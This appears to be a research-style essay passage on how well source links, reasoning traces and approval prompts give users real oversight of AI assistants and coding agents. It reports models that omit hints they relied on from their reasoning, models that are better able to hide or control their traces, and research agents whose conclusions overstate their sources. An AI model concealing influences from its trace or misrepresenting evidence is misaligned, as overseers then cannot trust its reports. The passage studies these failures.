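Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times a model could use its search tools. With a limit of 2 uses, 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's passed the factual check. With a limit of 150, the rates were 17% and 58%. At every limit, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant. A long research report may therefore look better sourced than a quick answer but have less reliable citations. Ordinary chatbot answers based on one or two searches may do better than the main results suggest.

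Amani and colleagues checked every claim in an answer, including claims with no citation nearby. The citation immediately after a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time. For many other claims, the support was on a page cited elsewhere in the answer, or on one the chatbot had found but not cited. The remaining 15% to 20% or more of claims had no support in anything the chatbot had retrieved.

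A user who finds that the nearest link doesn't support a claim can't conclude that the claim is false, because another page may support it. But claims that the adjacent citation didn't support were less accurate on average. In ChatGPT's answers, they scored 2.84 for factuality on a five-point scale, compared with 3.47 for supported claims.

#### Claims that go further than their sources

Cited pages sometimes support a claim only in part. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) quotes a report that says AI models based on self-attention "require substantially fewer parameters" and are less prone to overfitting. The pages the report cites show these advantages in particular comparisons, but they also show that such models often have as many parameters as the alternatives or more, and can overfit more when data is scarce. A reader who opened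 one favourable page would probably think the claim was sound.

To measure this, Singha Roy and colleagues extracted the main conclusions from each report. One AI agent searched all the cited pages for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another looked for evidence against it or limits on it. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (matches the evidence) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant that the conclusion materially overstated the evidence. The table gives the results for the largest set of questions.

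| System | Materially overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The exact percentages depend on a difficult judgment. In a sample of scores of 3 or more, a human annotator agreed with only 62%. But the annotators also disagreed with each other fairly often, and the differences between systems are large.

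The systems often cited pages they had not opened. Luna opened 95 of its 496 cited pages (19%), and Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). For the rest, they relied on search results, which gave Luna a median of 585 characters per page. That text would not have included a qualification further down the page.

Giving the models the full pages and telling them to match their claims to the evidence reduced the share of materially overstated claims from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The pages or the instruction alone helped less. In current products, a user who reads a whole cited page may well see more of it than the model did.

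### Pages that support the claim but are unreliable

A cited page can support an assistant's answer and still be wrong. This is a concern partly because AI systems now write many web pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, such as whether the drugs Zofran and bisacodyl can be taken together. The 2,848 responses cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted the text of 19,154 of these pages and checked it with Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 3,056 of them, or 16%, as AI-written.

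The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These figures are for the products on their public websites, not for particular model versions. The paper says environmental questions had the highest proportion of AI-generated sources, but its own percentages are higher for health (16.3%) than for the environment (13.3%) or politics (11.1%).

Pangram correctly classified all 400 texts in one test, half of them by people and half by AI. But it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists and other experts had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same share of the cited pages and never flagged a human text by mistake, the true proportion would be

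$$\frac{3{,}056}{(1-0.314) \times 19{,}154} \approx 23\%$$

Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check whether the flagged pages were correct, so the 16% is not an error rate. An AI-generated page can be accurate. Some of the flagged pages were on a US government site that hosts medical papers, whose authors may have used AI only to polish their writing.

Factually.co, which had 28 flagged pages, is a clearer cause for concern. Its homepage describes it as an "AI-powered research tool" and includes the statement "Accuracy is hard." Someone who opens one of its pages to check a chatbot is comparing one AI answer with another, and both may have the same mistake, especially if they come from similar models.

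### Links added after the answer

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, the chatbot got its relevant citations only after GPT-4 had written the answer. A page cited this way may still be good evidence for the claim, but GPT-4 did not use it to write the answer.

Searching after answering also favours pages that agree with the answer. Suppose an assistant answers from memory that two medicines are safe together, then searches for that statement and links to a page that repeats it. The user sees one supporting page and none of the pages that disagree. An assistant that searched with an open question before answering could still choose its sources selectively, but it would have had a chance to find the disagreement.

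It is unclear how often this happens in commercial products. Amani and colleagues found that at least 95% of cited addresses came from the chatbots' own search results, so most links are not recalled from training, but that doesn't show that the cited pages influenced the answers.

A user who asks the same question again may also get different sources, even if the answer stays the same. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT the same 80 questions 20 times each. With GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the pages it retrieved for a question appeared in only one of the 20 attempts.

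Researchers could directly test whether an answer depends on a retrieved page by changing the page's text and checking whether the answer changes. They have used a similar method to test reasoning traces.

### Testing reasoning with a hint

Researchers test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different option from its first answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the trace includes any mention of relying on the hint. An unfaithful trace might contain a long argument for C based on the facts of the question but no mention of the professor.

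Some switches would have happened without the hint, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose that on 1,000 questions with four options, a model switches to the hinted option 120 times and to one of the two remaining options 20 times. Chance seems to produce about 10 switches per option, so the hint caused about 110 of the 120. If 30 traces mention the hint, the rate is 30 out of 110, or 27%, instead of 30 out of 120, or 25%.

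Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this method, with a correction for chance, to two models from early 2025. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the model had used it, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace was not a sign that the model had disclosed the hint.

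These percentages may not hold for current models or for every kind of task. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so the trace can easily omit the hint. In a long calculation, the model may need to write out intermediate results to reach the answer, so the trace is more likely to contain the steps that mattered. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues on similar lines that reading traces is a promising way to detect misbehaviour, although it misses some and may stop working as models change.

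OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) supports the concern that reasoning traces may not remain informative. It does not use hints but measures models' ability to solve problems without writing out any reasoning and to control what their written reasoning contains, both of which would make traces less informative.

The researchers found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some design changes also help. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on text that other models wrote can both increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces. But it calls reasoning without writing and control over the trace imperfect proxies, and a model that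 can leave something out of its trace doesn't necessarily do so in ordinary use.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also finds in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models can now solve more problems without visible reasoning.

### What a summary can lose

In most commercial products, the user reads a summary of the trace, so information can be lost in the trace and again in the summary. In an invented example, a trace about the two medicines might state that the model recalls a guideline, isn't sure it covers this dose, can't check, and will answer yes because most such combinations are safe. The summary might state that the model considered the relevant guidelines and concluded that the combination is safe. This summary could be accurate, but the user wouldn't see that the answer was partly a guess.

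Summaries can also drop rejected alternatives, failed attempts and exact wording. The developer whose software stopped Claude when its thinking called a fix "pragmatic" relied on that word being kept. A summary may also make a muddled trace look orderly, hiding confusion that a user might have taken as a warning.

How often summaries of reasoning lose something important is unknown, but there is related evidence from summaries of scientific texts. In a 2025 study cited by Singha Roy and colleagues, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by ten language models with summaries by people. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to generalise too broadly. Reasoning traces are a different kind of text, but such summaries leave out qualifications like "this may not cover the dose".

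Summaries also make hint tests harder to repeat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, so anyone could check whether it mentioned a hint. With a later model that returns only a summary, an outside researcher who finds no mention can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out. The company could tell because it has both the trace and the summary. If traces mention the hint 25% of the time and summaries keep 80% of those mentions, users would see the hint mentioned only 20% of the time.

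### Evidence about the claim and evidence about the model

Suppose an assistant says that two medicines are safe together and cites the manufacturer's leaflet, which warns against combining them. The leaflet is evidence against the answer whether the model read it, misread it or added the link afterwards. The user only needs to know that the leaflet is reliable and covers these medicines. A cited page that contradicts the answer is especially informative because a system that looks for supporting pages is more likely to find ones that agree.

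A reader can also check a reasoning trace as an argument, as in the earlier greatest common divisor example, and the trace doesn't need to be faithful for that. Faithfulness matters when a user reads the trace to find out why the model gave its answer, for example whether it consulted a file or just went along with the user's suggestion.

A trace with nothing suspicious in it says little about that unless traces usually reveal what influenced the answer. Let $u$ be the probability that a hint determined an answer and $m$ the chance that the trace then mentions it. If traces never mention a hint that had no influence, the probability that the hint determined the answer, given a trace that doesn't mention it, is

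$$\frac{u(1-m)}{u(1-m)+(1-u)}$$

If $u$ is 50% and $m$ is the 25% measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reading a trace that doesn't mention the hint lowers the probability that the model used it only from 50% to 43%. With the 20% from the summaries example, the probability falls to 44%. If $m$ were 95%, it would fall to about 5%.

A trace is much more useful when it does include an admission. If it shows that the model couldn't find the leaflet and guessed, the user has good reason to check the answer elsewhere, even if most guesses go unmentioned.

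## Whether access on demand amounts to human oversight

A reasoning trace that shows the assistant guessed helps only if someone reads it in time to act on it. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its provision on human oversight, *Article 14* (European Commission), requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and sets out what those people must be able to do.

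### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14, overseers are people assigned to the job, and the system must enable them to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Source links and reasoning displays help with some of these more than others.

| The overseer must be able to | What an optional link or reasoning display adds |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | Reasoning may reveal an anomaly, but neither feature explains the system's general limits |
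| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically (automation bias) | Little, and links that nobody opens can increase trust |
| Interpret the output correctly | Both can help a user who opens them |
| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Both can supply a reason to do so |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Reasoning shown during the work can prompt this, but a link in a finished answer can't |

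Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly describes what overseers must be able to do, so a company could argue that a collapsed reasoning display makes the output interpretable even if the overseer never opens it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a name. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities.

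Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. These are AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, lifts and vehicles, and systems for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, credit checks, education and border control. Classification depends largely on the purpose the provider intends. Article 14 therefore usually doesn't apply when someone asks a general chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, however harmful a wrong answer might be. It probably does apply to a tool built on the same model that an employer buys to rank job applicants.

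Whether general-purpose chatbots count as high-risk under the EU AI Act isn't settled. *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, warns that a general-purpose system's classification may depend on whether its provider has clearly excluded high-risk uses. Another firm, Arthur Cox, explains that under the same draft guidelines human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, so companies can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer.

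None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Systems on the Annex III list must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and official guidelines. Fadilpašić's *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (2026) reports that some rules for ordinary chatbots did take effect in August 2026, but they concern transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

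### What data protection regulators call meaningful

European and British data protection law restricts decisions that seriously affect a person, such as refusing a benefit, when a computer makes them without meaningful human involvement. Regulators must therefore define "meaningful", and they look at what the reviewer actually did.

In its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says a human reviewer should assess the decision, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limitations, and have the authority to change the outcome. This has to happen for every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks aren't enough.

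A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* resembles access on demand. A recruiting tool scores each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can also open the candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager could have opened the answers.

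The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS considers oversight "effective" only if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. The paper cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, the radiologists were significantly less accurate, whatever their experience, even though they could see the mammogram itself.

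Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises Dutch guidance that human assessors should consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm didn't use. Someone who reads only a model's reasoning would probably not meet this standard, since the reasoning can't include information the model never had.

These rules cover decisions that organisations make about other people. They don't apply to a person using a chatbot for their own purposes, and checking every answer to an ICO standard would defeat the purpose of asking. But the recruiting case shows that a person can have full access and authority and still exercise no control over a particular result.

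### The argument in five premises

Access on demand gives users oversight only if the material is available and reliable, someone looks at it, and the reader can recognise an error in it and act in time. The evidence that these conditions hold varies a great deal.

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The material is available | Only about 6% to 7% of ChatGPT's answers had source links in recent estimates, and Claude Code hides its reasoning by default |
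| Someone looks | Pew's panel clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview |
| It is reliable | Under half of GPT-5.4's claims passed a strict check against their cited pages, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned hints it had used 25% of the time |
| The reader can recognise an error | Readers noticed roughly 63% of planted contradictions and 28% of omissions in the study by Park and colleagues |
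| The reader can act in time | Schwartz had weeks to withdraw his invented cases, but an agent may finish a harmful action before its user reads anything |

All five have to hold for the same error. Let $a$, $l$, $r$, $e$ and $t$ be the chances that each premise holds, in the order of the table, given that the earlier ones did. The chance that a user corrects an error is then

$$P(\text{corrected}) = a \times l \times r \times e \times t$$

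Suppose every answer has sources, and users check them for 5% of answers. When an answer is wrong, suppose the sources expose the error 75% of the time, users who check recognise an exposed error 60% of the time, and they act on it soon enough 90% of the time. With these invented figures, users would correct about 2% of errors in time (0.05 × 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.90). Even if sources always exposed the error and users who checked always recognised it and acted in time, this would rise only to 5%, because users would still not check the other 95% of answers.

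If users looked every time and nothing else changed, the result would be about 40%. Showing the material by default probably wouldn't achieve that, because students in the tutoring study soon spent only a few seconds on explanations that opened automatically.

The argument therefore fails for most individual answers. A defender of access on demand can accept this and reply that users don't need to check most answers.

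### Checking when the stakes are high

A low click rate is compatible with good judgement. If one question in 100 is important, and people open the sources for every important answer and no others, the click rate is 1%. The logs described earlier don't separate questions by importance, so they can't rule this out.

Kim and colleagues found that people were no more likely to open sources when the AI was wrong. Users might still check more when more depends on the answer, because they often know the stakes before they know whether the answer is right.

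Users don't always know when the stakes are high. Someone who asks in passing about a headache tablet may not know that it interacts with another medicine. High-stakes work can also leave little time for checking, as in the Overstock case, where the local lawyer received the drafts on the day they were due.

Approval rates in Claude Code are some evidence that people choose what to examine. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan determines the work that follows, so it makes sense to read it more carefully. But users can reject a plan simply because they would prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

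### A few checkers protecting everyone

A Wikipedia editor who corrects a bad reference protects every later reader, and a few careful users might do the same for a chatbot. If each person checks with probability $c$, and $n$ people receive the same error, the chance that at least one of them checks is

$$1-(1-c)^n$$

With $c$ at 1% and $n$ at 300, this is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Even a click rate this low would be enough to put almost any widespread error in front of someone.

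That person still has to recognise the error and report it to someone who can fix it. The table uses invented figures for both steps: 60% of checkers recognise the error, and one in ten of those report it. The 60% is, however, close to the estimates for contradictions and hallucinations in the study by Park and colleagues.

| People who receive the same error | Someone checks | Someone checks and recognises it | Someone reports it |
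|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 10% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 45% | 6% |
| 300 | 95% | 84% | 16% |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

On these assumptions, the first report would come on average from about the 1,700th person to receive the error. Even if the company fixed the error immediately, it would be too late for most of the people who had received it earlier.

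The formula also holds only if checkers are spread evenly. Suppose half of all errors reach groups in which 2% of people check, and the other half reach groups in which nobody does. The average checking rate is still 1%, but the chance that someone among 300 recipients checks falls from 95% to about 50%. Errors on subjects that attract few curious readers could last a long time.

The reply depends above all on the same error reaching many people. Unlike Wikipedia, a chatbot writes a new answer each time. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise their lease or repair their own code gets text that nobody else may see. In that case $n$ is 1, and the chance of a check is back to 1%.

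Differently worded answers can still share a mistake. If a model has learned the wrong dose of a drug, it may repeat that dose in thousands of conversations, and one good report from a user could lead the company to the cause. But the company may not recognise from a report about one private conversation that the fault is general.

One reader can be enough to catch errors if finding them is in that reader's interest. Avianca's lawyers had a strong reason to look up the cases Schwartz cited, but most people who ask a chatbot a question have no opponent checking the answer.

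### Records for later investigation

Sources and reasoning that nobody opened at the time can still help explain a bad decision afterwards. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends recording every operator override and auditing a sample of the decision logs, for example 10%.

Sampling is much better at measuring errors than at catching them. An auditor who reads one log in ten will miss nine out of ten isolated mistakes. But if 5% of answers are wrong, carefully checking 1,000 randomly chosen answers would estimate that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. A company could use that estimate to decide whether to fix the system, even if its users never open the sources or reasoning.

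Audits also need a readable record, which Claude Code's local files don't provide by default. A later investigation doesn't meet the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement, because the decision has taken effect by then.

Besides record-keeping, the checklist suggests limiting each reviewer's workload, measuring how often they detect errors, and regularly planting anomalies to see whether reviewers respond. The EDPS warns that even well-designed oversight is no "silver bullet", and that an organisation shouldn't deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

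### How users supervise coding agents

An AI agent takes actions such as editing files and running code. The person supervising it can approve each step, or let it run and intervene only when something seems wrong, which is oversight by exception. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how Claude Code users divided their supervision between these two approaches in late 2025 and early 2026. In this data, a turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

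| Claude Code users | Sessions with every action approved automatically | Turns the user interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| New | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | 5% (around 10 sessions) |
| Experienced | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve actions one at a time, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when necessary. The company says oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets the same data as showing that experienced users give Claude more freedom without intervening much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but it rose by only 4 percentage points.

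Many interruptions had nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. If the 32% also applies to experienced users, they interrupted with context or a correction in about

$$0.09 \times 0.32 \approx 3\%$$

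of turns. Whether 3% is high or low depends on how many turns needed correcting, which Anthropic's data don't show.

The figures also don't prove that experience changes how people supervise Claude. They cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in mid-February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who use Claude that heavily may have supervised it differently from the start.

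People were also less involved in complex tasks, where involvement would be harder. When developers called Anthropic's models directly, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Users could probably undo most mistakes if they noticed them, since Claude, which classified the actions, judged only 0.8% of all actions irreversible.

Agents can help people oversee them by pausing to ask for clarification. On complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it. Users see these questions without having to open anything, but the agent asks only when it recognises that it is unsure.

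### Automated checks on every action

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, possibly because almost all the requests are safe. To test whether people would stop a dangerous one, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for.

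Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. Anthropic also tested the commands on the automated check in Claude Code's "auto mode", which blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same.

This result is especially strong evidence against the view that access amounts to oversight, because most of the five premises held. The command was on the screen by default, the text was accurate, and the tester could refuse before anything ran. The failures must therefore have happened because testers didn't read the command or didn't recognise the danger. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk.

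Human review added almost nothing to the automated check in this experiment. People stopped only 6 commands that the check had allowed, so using both would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Anthropic published these figures while arguing for a change to its product. In August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans.

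Automated review avoids fatigue and doesn't depend on someone choosing to open a display, but it can also be wrong. The check still missed 7% of the synthetic attacks after Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had attacked it and Anthropic had strengthened it. It is also built to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment, so it would pass code that runs safely but calculates the wrong tax.

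Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers depend on. Judging by the testers' results, these reviews would work better early in a session than after someone has approved 50 routine commands.
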